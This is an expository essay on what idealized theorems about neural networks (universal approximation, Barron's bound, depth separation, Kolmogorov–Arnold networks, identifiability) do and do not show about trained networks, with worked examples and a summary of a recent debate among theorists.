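# What Idealized Theorems about Neural Networks License Empirically

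## How a theorem can be true and still not describe a trained network

An idealized theorem about neural networks is a proved statement that relies on assumptions, or describes objects, that no trained network matches exactly. It may concern a network with infinitely many neurons, or a computer that never rounds a number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often appeal to such theorems when arguing about what real systems will or cannot do. A proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether the conclusion holds for a particular language model is a separate, usually empirical question. A theorem's *license* is what the theorem and stated evidence together entitle someone to believe or do about trained networks.

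### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, its *parameters*. A simple one has the form

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$. Each term in the sum is a *neuron*, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The $n$ neurons form a hidden layer of *width* $n$. Deep networks stack many layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

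Developers start from random parameters and then adjust them. They choose a *loss* $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of training examples, and lower it by *gradient descent*, which repeats one small step:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters downhill. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, developers usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is called *stochastic gradient descent*. The trained model is the same formula $f$ with the particular setting of $\theta$ they have when they stop.

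*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with access to a training run can record every parameter and every gradient. Training is hard to analyze because it is so complex. Current systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and the equations of training couple all those parameters to one another. Theorists therefore prove theorems about simpler systems.

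### Four forms of theorem and four gaps

An *existence theorem* shows that a network with a given property exists, but not that training finds it. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (LawrenceC, 2026) recounts one that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2016. For any $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, with any labels, some two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ parameters reproduces every label. The proof builds this network by hand, without gradient descent. One first chooses a direction ($d$ numbers) along which all the points land at different positions, then places the threshold of one neuron just below each position ($n$ numbers). The $n$ output weights then follow from $n$ linear equations, which one can solve one at a time, starting from the lowest point.

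An *impossibility theorem* shows that no system in a defined class can have a certain property. For example, Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single learning strategy generalizes (performs well on examples outside its training set) when the data may be arbitrary.

Limit theorems describe what happens as some quantity grows without bound or shrinks to zero. In many of them, that quantity is the network's width. Another common limit sends the learning rate to zero while increasing the number of steps to compensate, so that the discrete steps of gradient descent become a continuous path called *gradient flow*. Guarantees set bounds on how a model or procedure can behave. A generalization bound limits the error on new data, and a certificate proves that a model's output stays the same for every input in a defined set.

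A theorem of any of these forms can be correct and still fail to describe a trained network. Sometimes the theorem is about something that cannot exist, such as a network with infinitely many neurons, a computer that stores exact real numbers, or a training run with a learning rate of zero. Gradient flow is an example of the last kind. Suppose the loss is $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, with curvature $\lambda$. Under gradient flow $\theta(t)=\theta(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$, so the parameter converges to the minimum for every positive $\lambda$. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=15$ the factor is $-0.5$, and $\theta$ converges. With $\lambda=30$ the factor is $-2$, and $\theta$ doubles in size at every step. Gradient descent diverges once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. The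 theorem that gradient flow always converges to the minimum is still true in that case, but it doesn't describe the diverging run.

Other theorems concern objects that could exist but assume something false of trained models. The no-free-lunch theorem is about arbitrary data, but the images and text that networks train on have structure a learner can exploit. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues exactly solved the training of deep linear networks, which are networks with the nonlinear function $\phi$ removed. They also assumed that the inputs have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, that the starting weights already line up with the task, and that training follows gradient flow. None of this is true of a language model. They derived that the network learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first. Yet Simon and colleagues report that ordinary nonlinear networks also tend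 to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. A conclusion can therefore hold even when the proof's assumptions are false, but experiments then have to support it in place of the proof.

A theorem can also fail to describe a trained network because it applies only at sizes nobody can reach. An *asymptotic* theorem describes behaviour as some size grows and leaves the constants unstated. Suppose the error of an approximation at width $n$ is at most $C/\sqrt{n}$. If $C$ is 1, a width of ten thousand guarantees an error of at most 0.01. If $C$ is a million, the same guarantee requires $10^{16}$ neurons in a layer. The error tends to zero in both cases. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren, who are enthusiastic about such limits, acknowledge in *Mean field sequence* that the rigorous theorems about wide networks require widths that are enormous relative to the training data, and that no real model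 is anywhere near that large.

The remaining gap is between the property a theorem proves and the property people want. It is the easiest gap to overlook, since the theorem may apply fully to a real network. The hand-built network above fits its training labels, but its user needs correct answers on new inputs. A certificate may cover every image within a small distance of a given photograph, but an attacker can pick an image further away.

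Hoogland made similar criticisms some years ago in *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, objecting to classical learning theory's assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. Hoogland expected a useful replacement to build on singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data.

### The limit of a property and the property of the limit

Limit theorems need extra care because "the limit" can mean two different things. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton proposes that an *approximation* is an inexact description of a system, while an *idealization* is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, a stone dropped through thin air has a speed of very nearly $gt$ after a short time $t$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. As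 a description of that stone, $gt$ is an approximation. An imaginary second stone falling in a vacuum, for which $gt$ is exactly right, is an idealization. One can always get an approximation from an idealization by discarding the imaginary system and keeping the formula, but it is not always possible to start with a formula and find an imaginary system that obeys it.

Norton's best example needs only school geometry. Take a sphere of radius 1 and stretch it in one direction, so that it becomes an ellipsoid with half-length $a$. Its volume is $4\pi a/3$. As $a$ grows, its surface area gets ever closer to $\pi^2 a$. The ratio of surface to volume therefore tends to

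$$\frac{\pi^2 a}{4\pi a/3}=\frac{3\pi}{4}\approx 2.36.$$

Meanwhile the shape converges to an infinite cylinder of radius 1, in the sense that the sides of any middle section of fixed length become arbitrarily straight. The ratio for that cylinder is its circumference over its cross-sectional area, $2\pi/\pi=2$, which differs from the limit of the ratios.

The missing 0.36 comes from the tapering ends. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the centre to the tip, the ellipsoid has radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Halfway along, that is 0.87, and it stays 0.87 however long the ellipsoid gets. Thinner sections have more surface for their volume, and adding up over the whole length gives

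$$2\cdot\frac{\int_0^1\sqrt{1-t^2}\,dt}{\int_0^1(1-t^2)\,dt}=2\cdot\frac{\pi/4}{2/3}=\frac{3\pi}{4}.$$

An infinite cylinder has no ends, so it doesn't taper as an ellipsoid does. For an ellipsoid with $a=10$, the ratio of surface area to volume is about 2.37. The limit of the ratios is within half a percent of this, while the cylinder's ratio is about 15 percent too low. Making the ellipsoid longer would not bring its ratio down to the cylinder's.

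The limit of the finite shapes' ratios can also match the ratio of the infinite object. Norton's capsule, a cylinder of length $a$ with a hemisphere on each end, has the surface-to-volume ratio $(2\pi a+4\pi)/(\pi a+4\pi/3)$, which tends to 2 as $a$ grows, in agreement with the infinite cylinder. Capsules and ellipsoids thus approach the same infinite object but have different limiting ratios, so the properties of the infinite cylinder don't determine the limiting ratio unless we also know which finite shapes led to it. Sometimes there is no infinite object. A sphere of radius $r$ has ratio $3/r$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows, but there is no infinite sphere with ratio zero, since every point in space lies at a finite distance from any centre.

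Physicists face the same problem. A finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite chain can start to move spontaneously, with no cause and no source of energy. Norton observes that when the two conflict, physicists adjust the infinite system until it matches the finite ones. For limits of this kind, he advises keeping the limiting formula and dropping the infinite system, because the infinite system adds risk and no further information. Dropping it need not lose much of scientific value, since Fletcher (2018), in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome*, argues that approximations, like models, can capture a phenomenon's essential features by stripping away detail.

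For neural networks, Norton's distinction separates two easily confused kinds of claim. A theorem may show that test error tends to some value as width grows. That value is an approximation for wide networks, but we still have to find out how wide they must be for it to be accurate. A theorem may instead describe how an infinitely wide network behaves, in which case someone must also show that large finite networks behave the same way. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists must shrink a network's starting weights as its width grows, and that different rates of shrinking produce infinite networks that learn in qualitatively different ways. The amount of data also matters. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the limiting network can fit its data perfectly but does not reproduce scaling laws, the regular fall in test loss as models grow.

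### The dispute over what idealized theory is worth

Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. They concede that nobody has made it precise or proved it, and they say it would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that could not be obtained any other way.

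They argue more broadly that a science of training is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics* by analogy with the branches of physics. It favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, partly because classical guarantees worked for simple models but couldn't explain why neural networks performed as well as they did. Predictions about typical networks also have the advantage that an experiment can show them to be wrong.

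The bowl calculation above is one of the better examples. Define the *sharpness* of a network's loss as its curvature in the most steeply curved direction, which was $\lambda$ in the bowl. Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and computed each gradient on the full training set. Sharpness rose and then hovered at or just above $2/\eta$, and changing the learning rate moved the plateau accordingly. The bowl calculation correctly predicts the height of that plateau, but it also predicts that training will diverge once sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and these runs did not diverge. Only experiments could show which of these predictions held for trained networks. Damian and colleagues later traced the difference to terms in the loss that a quadratic bowl lacks. As the parameters oscillate across the steep direction, those terms move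 them towards flatter regions, and the sharpness falls again. Theorists still cannot explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and they have not fully extended the account to the random batches that developers use.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that theorems in idealized limits rarely come with observable predictions for real models, and that without them no experiment can count against the theorems. The paper proposes deriving a *signature*, a measurable pattern, from each idea and stating in advance where it should appear and where it should fade. A plateau that moves with the learning rate is one such signature.

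Test loss is an average over many inputs, so a model can have an excellent test loss and still do something terrible on a rare input. A theory of the average may not predict such failures. This drawback of focusing on averages matters more to alignment researchers than to most others.

In late April 2026, LawrenceC made the sceptical case in a run of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use. LawrenceC's *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* accepts the retreat from worst-case bounds. It concludes that any successful account of generalization must depend on the data and the training algorithm, and must give up on bounding the worst case over a whole class of networks. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, criticizes the work that came afterwards, arguing that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already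 knew. The notable exception is the maximal update parametrization (μP), a method for choosing training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. LawrenceC adds that even μP can be derived from a simple toy model or found by trial, and that the engineers LawrenceC had talked to had not found the academic theory useful for language models.

The review's sharpest point is that learning mechanics does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network. Simon and colleagues would accept this description. They leave that job to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. They compare that field to biology and their own to physics. They also think that theories of small parts of the system can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. But a safety researcher who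 needs to know what one model will do could reasonably find this division of labour unsatisfying.

Vaintrob, who works on mean field theory (a family of infinite-width methods borrowed from physics), had made the general case for idealization before these posts appeared. In Vaintrob and Lauren's words, "any interpretation must ultimately rely on some idealization". When researchers claim to understand a mechanism inside a network, they are claiming that the network behaves much like a simplified model that they do understand. That model does not exist, but if this were a fatal objection, it would rule out interpretability as well as infinite-width theory, so it is more useful to ask which idealizations fit real networks.

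Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel offer a case where a theorem fits well. They studied two-layer networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Starting from infinite width, they derived the statistical distribution of the trained neurons, then confirmed the result at large but realistic widths. Their derivation recovered a trigonometric method that interpretability researchers had earlier found by inspection. They also predicted how much data the network needs before it switches from memorizing answers to computing them. The match is impressive, but the problem is very small and the result is for an idealized Bayesian form of learning. It is unclear how much this should change anyone's view of large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that many much-studied puzzles, including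 this kind of delayed switch, occur in real applications.

Vaintrob also replied to LawrenceC with an analogy, in a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. In the analogy, people before the Second World War fear that the sun will destroy the earth. Their physics consists of rough heuristics, an exact treatment of the hydrogen atom, and a few limits that hold in different conditions. None of it explains the sun, but the same methods, developed further, led to a physics that does. Vaintrob argued that rejecting each tool because it explains only a fraction of the observations misunderstands how theories grow.

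LawrenceC replied that the physicists had far more to show. By the 1930s they knew from spectral lines what the sun consists of. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh slightly more than one helium nucleus, and Eddington had proposed that difference as the source of the sun's energy. LawrenceC thinks deep learning has scaling laws, which correspond to the astronomers' statistical relations between stars, but only rudimentary counterparts to the sun's composition and energy source. A closer parallel might be Kelvin, who estimated the sun's age at about 20 million years because he didn't know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy. More work within Kelvin's assumptions would not have corrected the figure. LawrenceC wants much more research on theory, but asks each programme for either a clear new insight, as relativity was, or interesting empirical results.

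Three days after publishing the review of learning mechanics, LawrenceC partly changed position, following conversations with Vaintrob and others and much rereading. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the mean field tradition, and the mathematics behind μP that grew out of it, with cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC still considers it far from established that theory will explain why trained networks generalize and which features they learn, and agreed in the comments that μP probably does very little for safety.

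## Theorems that a suitable network exists

The best-known theorem about neural networks, the *universal approximation theorem*, is an existence theorem. It shows that a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, provided the layer is wide enough. Several researchers proved versions of it in 1989, including Cybenko and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. The theorem doesn't cover training, though papers often cite it to explain why neural networks are so capable.

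### Universal approximation from bumps

Let $K$ be a bounded region of input space that includes its own boundary, such as the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. For any continuous function $g$ on $K$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, the theorem supplies a width $n$ and parameters such that

$$\max_{x\in K}\left|\,g(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\right|<\varepsilon.$$

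*Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) attributes the most general version of the theorem to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, who proved that for a continuous $\phi$ the theorem holds exactly when $\phi$ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding neurons cannot raise the degree of the network's output. If $\phi$ is a cubic, for example, every neuron computes a cubic, and the sum of any number of cubics has degree at most three.

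*Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) gives a simple proof for networks with one input. The proof assumes that the target function $g$ never changes faster than $\rho$ per unit of input, and it uses neurons that output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. The thresholds are $\varepsilon/\rho$ apart, and each neuron adds the amount by which $g$ has changed since the previous threshold. The network's output is a step function that equals $g$ at every threshold and differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in between. For a function with slope at most 5, this construction uses 500 neurons per unit of input to get within 0.01.

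With several inputs, one threshold neuron changes the output across half of the space, so the proof combines neurons to change it only over a small box. Four ReLU neurons can make a plateau that equals 1 while one coordinate lies in a chosen interval and drops to 0 just outside it. Adding up such plateaus for all $d$ coordinates, subtracting $d-1$, and applying one more ReLU gives a bump that equals 1 when every coordinate lies in its interval and 0 when any coordinate is clearly outside. The proof then covers the input space with boxes so small that $g$ barely varies within each, and sets the height of each bump to the value of $g$ there.

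This construction uses two hidden layers, and because the bumps have sloping edges, it controls only the average error. Hornik and colleagues used only one hidden layer and controlled the maximum error, but their proof is less direct. The product of two cosines is a sum of two cosines, so sums and products of one-layer cosine networks are also one-layer cosine networks. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that these networks can approximate every continuous function. The last step of the proof replaces each cosine with a combination of ordinary neurons.

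### The cost of handling every function

Dividing the unit cube in $d$ dimensions into boxes of side $\delta$ gives $1/\delta^d$ boxes. The small images of handwritten digits that beginners train networks on have 784 pixels. If we divide each pixel's brightness range into ten, we get $10^{784}$ boxes, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, and each bump takes 3,137 neurons.

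Telgarsky notes that even for functions with a bounded rate of change, a class of networks that can approximate all of them needs complexity that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A better proof would therefore not lower this requirement much.

However, that complexity does not always require many neurons. Ismailov describes a network with two hidden layers and only $3d+2$ neurons that approximates every continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy. For the digit pictures this means 2,354 neurons. In the simplest version, the graph of the function $\phi$ contains all polynomials with rational coefficients, laid end to end along the number line and joined smoothly. Any one-variable function we might want is close to one of these polynomials, and a neuron can select that polynomial by shifting its input to the right place. The digits of a few offsets then hold the information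 that would have filled all those boxes. That information would not fit on a computer that stores 32 or 64 binary digits per number, so this theorem needs exact real arithmetic.

### Barron's bound

In 1993 Barron avoided the exponential cost by giving up on arbitrary functions. We can write a well-behaved function $g$ as a combination of waves, where $\hat g(w)$ gives the strength of the wave with frequency $w$. The *Barron norm* adds up these strengths and counts high frequencies more heavily:

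$$C=2\pi\int\|w\|\,|\hat g(w)|\,dw.$$

In Telgarsky's version of the result, for any distribution of inputs within distance 1 of the origin, some network with $m$ threshold neurons (plus a constant) has a mean squared error of at most $4C^2/m$. The dimension $d$ does not appear in this bound.

The proof first rewrites each wave as a combination of infinitely many threshold neurons, so that $g$ itself becomes an infinitely wide network. It then draws $m$ of those neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error falls as $1/m$ however many neurons there are to draw from. At least one sample must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network with this accuracy exists, but the proof doesn't identify it.

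The bell-shaped function $e^{-\pi\|x\|^2}$ in 784 dimensions has a Barron norm of about 70, so two million neurons are enough for a typical error of 0.1. A layer that wide could be built. For other functions the Barron norm $C$ grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the number of neurons the bound requires. To apply the bound to digit recognition, we would need the Barron norm of the function that takes pictures to digits, but we don't know that function, which is why we train a network to learn it.

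### Depth and the triangle wave

Universal approximation needs only one hidden layer, which leaves open why anyone would use more. Telgarsky's answer starts from a triangle:

$$\Delta(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

As its input goes from 0 to 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. When a second copy of $\Delta$ takes the first copy's output as its input, it goes through one whole triangle while the first copy rises and another while the first copy falls. Two copies therefore give two triangles, three copies give four, and $L$ copies give $2^{L-1}$.

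Telgarsky proved that for every $L\ge2$, a ReLU network with $3L^2+6$ neurons and $2L^2+4$ layers can exactly compute the wave made by composing $L^2+2$ copies of a tent-shaped function, while every ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and at most $2^L$ neurons has an average error of at least $1/32$ on $[0,1]$. For $L=20$, the deep network has 1,206 neurons in 804 layers, while a network with at most 20 layers has at least that average error even with a million neurons.

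The graph of any ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and the proof counts them. Adding neurons to a layer adds pieces, while adding layers multiplies them. A network with $m$ neurons in $L$ layers has at most $(2m/L)^L$ pieces, which is about $10^{100}$ for the 20-layer network. The deep wave has about $10^{121}$ evenly spaced pieces, so the shallower network's graph must be straight across nearly all of the wave's teeth.

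A computer could not draw this wave using standard 64-bit numbers. Each application of $\Delta$ uses up one binary digit of the input, and a stored number between ½ and 1 has only 53 binary digits, so after 54 applications every such number is exactly zero. Telgarsky's notes also contain a less extreme example. A sum of $i$ triangle waves approximates $x^2$ to within $4^{-(i+1)}$, so a deep network needs only a few more neurons for each fourfold gain in accuracy. At any fixed depth, the number of neurons must instead grow as a power of the accuracy.

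Telgarsky thinks practical methods such as gradient descent are unlikely to find the constructed networks, and he described the question of why practitioners need so much depth as still open. The notes cite preliminary work by Hanin and Rolnick (2019), who found that networks near their random starting point have far fewer straight pieces than the maximum. This evidence is thin, and it concerns the start of training more than the end. So the theorem shows that depth can save an enormous number of neurons, but not that this is why deep networks work well in practice.

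The negative half of the theorem transfers much better to trained networks. If no ReLU network of a given size and depth can approximate the wave closely, then no trained ReLU network of that size and depth can either, regardless of the data or optimizer.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from functions of two. Arnold refuted the conjecture, and in 1957 Kolmogorov went further and showed that functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough. For two inputs between 0 and 1, every continuous $f$ satisfies

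$$f(x,y)=\sum_{q=1}^{5}\Phi_q\big(\varphi_{q,1}(x)+\varphi_{q,2}(y)\big).$$

With two inputs, there are five outer functions $\Phi_q$ and ten inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$. With $n$ inputs, there are $2n+1$ outer functions and $n(2n+1)$ inner ones. The equation is exact, and the inner functions are the same for every $f$, so only the outer ones change. The equation closely resembles a network with two hidden layers.

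Some functions have a simple formula of this kind. For example, $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$ uses two outer functions, both parabolas, and its inner functions are straight lines. But the theorem's ten inner functions are very strange, because the same ten must work for every continuous function.

In 1987 Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a foundation for multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) called it irrelevant in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks*, and argued the case at greater length in a memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989). A network has to be smooth to generalize and withstand noise, but Kolmogorov's inner functions are extremely jagged. A better proof could not always make them smooth, because Vitushkin had shown in 1954 that some functions of several variables cannot be represented in this way with differentiable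 functions of one variable. Girosi and Poggio also objected that the outer functions have no fixed form with adjustable parameters. Each depends on $f$ and takes at least as much information to write down as $f$ does, so learning them is no easier than learning $f$.

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that both difficulties disappear if we accept an approximation instead of an exact equation. The argument relies on Kolmogorov's construction, in which each inner function resembles a staircase with steps joined by steep slopes. A staircase in $x$ and another in $y$ divide the square into small boxes with gaps between them, and within each box both staircases are on a step. If the sums from different boxes land in different intervals, each sum identifies its box, and an outer function can map it to the value of $f$ there.

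This fails for points in the gaps, which is why the construction uses five terms. Their grids are copies shifted so that $x$ falls in a gap in at most one copy, and likewise $y$. At least three of the five copies therefore put the point in a box. Kolmogorov repeated the procedure at finer and finer scales, replacing each step with smaller steps, and the limit is a fractal. If we stop after finitely many rounds, we have only staircases, which ordinary neurons can approximate as closely as we like. The step heights are the adjustable parameters.

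Kůrková was right that approximation removes the jaggedness. But the outer staircase needs a separate step for each box, which again means $10^{784}$ steps for the digit pictures, so Girosi and Poggio's complaint about information still applies in a different form. Kůrková acknowledged that others had already proved universal approximation with fewer layers, but argued that a direct construction was still valuable because its neurons can be counted. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) later modified the theorem so that a smooth $f$ gives a well-behaved outer function. It interprets the formula as a deep network that uses most of its layers for the inner function, rather than as a network with two hidden layers.

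### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) revived the idea as a practical architecture, the *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN). In an ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), each connection multiplies its signal by a number and each neuron applies the same fixed function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own adjustable curve, and the neurons only add. The curves are splines, short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and training adjusts their coefficients.

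Liu and colleagues conceded the old objection that the one-variable functions in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem may be fractal and impossible to learn. They therefore dropped most of the theorem, allowing any width and any number of layers and requiring those functions to be smooth. They knew of no version of the theorem for these deeper networks.

Liu and colleagues instead proved a theorem for any function $f$ that already has an exact representation as a KAN with smooth enough curves. A KAN of the same shape, with splines of degree $k$ on $G$ intervals, can approximate $f$ with an error of at most $C\,G^{-(k+1)}$. For the usual cubic splines, doubling $G$ divides this bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs. The constant $C$ depends on $f$ and its representation, and Liu and colleagues left how $C$ grows with dimension to future work.

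The important assumption is that a smooth representation exists, which Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't guarantee. Liu and colleagues defended it by arguing that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and built from simple parts. Their example is $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$, which three layers of smooth curves can represent exactly but two perhaps cannot. The assumption seems reasonable for formulas from physics, but only experiments can settle whether it holds.

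Their own experiments favoured KANs on small scientific tasks. But a fair comparison is difficult because a KAN layer with typical settings has about 11 parameters per connection, where an MLP has one, and splines are slow to evaluate. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compared a KAN and an MLP with roughly 815,000 parameters each and found that the KAN needed 52.9 million arithmetic operations per input, while the MLP needed 1.63 million.

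*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with MLPs at equal parameter counts and at equal numbers of operations. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs did better at fitting seven of eight symbolic formulas at equal parameter counts, but the two were about level at equal numbers of operations. With spline activations, the MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula. The KANs' advantage therefore came from their splines, which can be justified without Kolmogorov's theorem.

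They also tested the original paper's claim that KANs are better at learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Networks learned to recognize handwritten digits in three stages, a few digits at a time. Afterwards the KANs scored zero on the digits from the first two stages, while an MLP of similar size still scored 74 and 65 percent.

Other comparisons had mixed results. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) found KANs more accurate at similar parameter counts, but they needed more operations. KANs had higher test accuracy on 9 of the 12 datasets in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026). On an aerodynamics problem, *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found a small but consistent advantage for MLPs, although the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. Newer designs may need less computation. One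 variant, in *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), matched MLPs on a function-fitting task with up to six times fewer operations.

Much of this disagreement may come from tuning. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) trained networks to find Skyrmions, stable lumps in a field that physicists use to model atomic nuclei. Solutions can be compared objectively by their energy, with lower energy being better. In more than a thousand runs, KANs looked far superior at default settings, but most of the gap disappeared once the researchers tuned the MLP's activation function and learning rate. KANs still needed fewer parameters and were more reliable for a given number of training steps, while tuned MLPs did at least as well for a given amount of computing time. Existence theorems could not have predicted these differences,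 since they guarantee good approximations for both architectures.

### From a possible network to a trained one

Telgarsky's notes include an identity that locates the gap precisely. Let $\bar f$ be the network that an existence theorem supplies and $\hat f$ the one that training returns. Write $\mathcal R$ for the error on new data and $\widehat{\mathcal R}$ for the error on the training set. Then

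$$\mathcal R(\hat f)=\big[\mathcal R(\hat f)-\widehat{\mathcal R}(\hat f)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathcal R}(\hat f)-\widehat{\mathcal R}(\bar f)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathcal R}(\bar f)-\mathcal R(\bar f)\big]+\mathcal R(\bar f).$$

An existence theorem bounds only $\mathcal R(\bar f)$. It does not establish whether training fits the data as well as $\bar f$ would, as measured by the difference $\widehat{\mathcal R}(\hat f)-\widehat{\mathcal R}(\bar f)$, or whether the trained network performs as well on new data as on its training data.

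The Skyrmion networks show how training can miss a solution that the architecture can represent. Each field has a *topological charge*, a whole number that no continuous deformation can change. The same network can represent fields with different charges. But gradient descent in small steps deforms the field continuously, so Hashimoto and colleagues argue that it cannot change the charge unless the field becomes singular somewhere. A run that starts with the wrong charge generally keeps it, so they first fit each network to a field with the right charge and then minimized the energy. More runs succeeded when this first fit was more accurate.

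A theorem that a network the size of a given language model can represent a procedure for planning ahead refutes the claim that no such network is possible. It gives no probability that training produces one. The same is true of transformers (the architecture behind language models) that theorists build by hand, and of networks they construct to defeat an interpretability method.

Going further requires evidence about training itself. The most direct evidence comes from training networks of the relevant type on realistic data, from many starting points, and measuring how often the behaviour appears. The KAN comparisons show that a difference between architectures can vanish when the learning rate and activation function change, so the experiments should vary these too. A theorem about gradient descent could also help if its assumptions about width, data and starting weights are close enough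 to the real case.

If a trained network behaves like the one a theorem constructs, that does not show that it uses the same mechanism, because many different networks compute nearly the same function on any set of test inputs. Showing that a model plans, and not just that its answers look planned, requires examining the trained network itself. Interpretability researchers did this when they found a trigonometric method inside networks that had learned modular addition.

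## Theorems on whether a network's representations can be recovered

Researchers who examine the inside of a trained network hope to find the quantities it computes with, which assumes that there is one right answer. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the observable data determine its hidden quantities uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering them. If a model is not identifiable, two people can fit the same data equally well with different hidden quantities and have no way to tell who is right, so a safety audit based on those quantities would be hard to trust.

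### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose a program draws pictures of a square from two hidden numbers, $z_1$ for its size and $z_2$ for its brightness. It picks each number independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. We see only the pictures. The joint density of the two numbers is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

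$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},$$

and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotate them back, and then draw the square as before. It would produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. But making a square larger at constant brightness changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the second program's factors mix size with brightness. Even infinitely many pictures could not tell us which program drew them.

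Rotation can destroy independence when the factors are not Gaussian. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are no longer independent. In 1994 Comon used this kind of difference from the Gaussian case to show that independent non-Gaussian factors are identifiable when the data are linear mixtures of them. Pictures are not linear mixtures of size and brightness, however, and when the mixing is nonlinear, independent factors are again not identifiable in general.

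Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this in a strong form. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its numbers. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a density. It shows that infinitely many invertible functions $f$ leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one:

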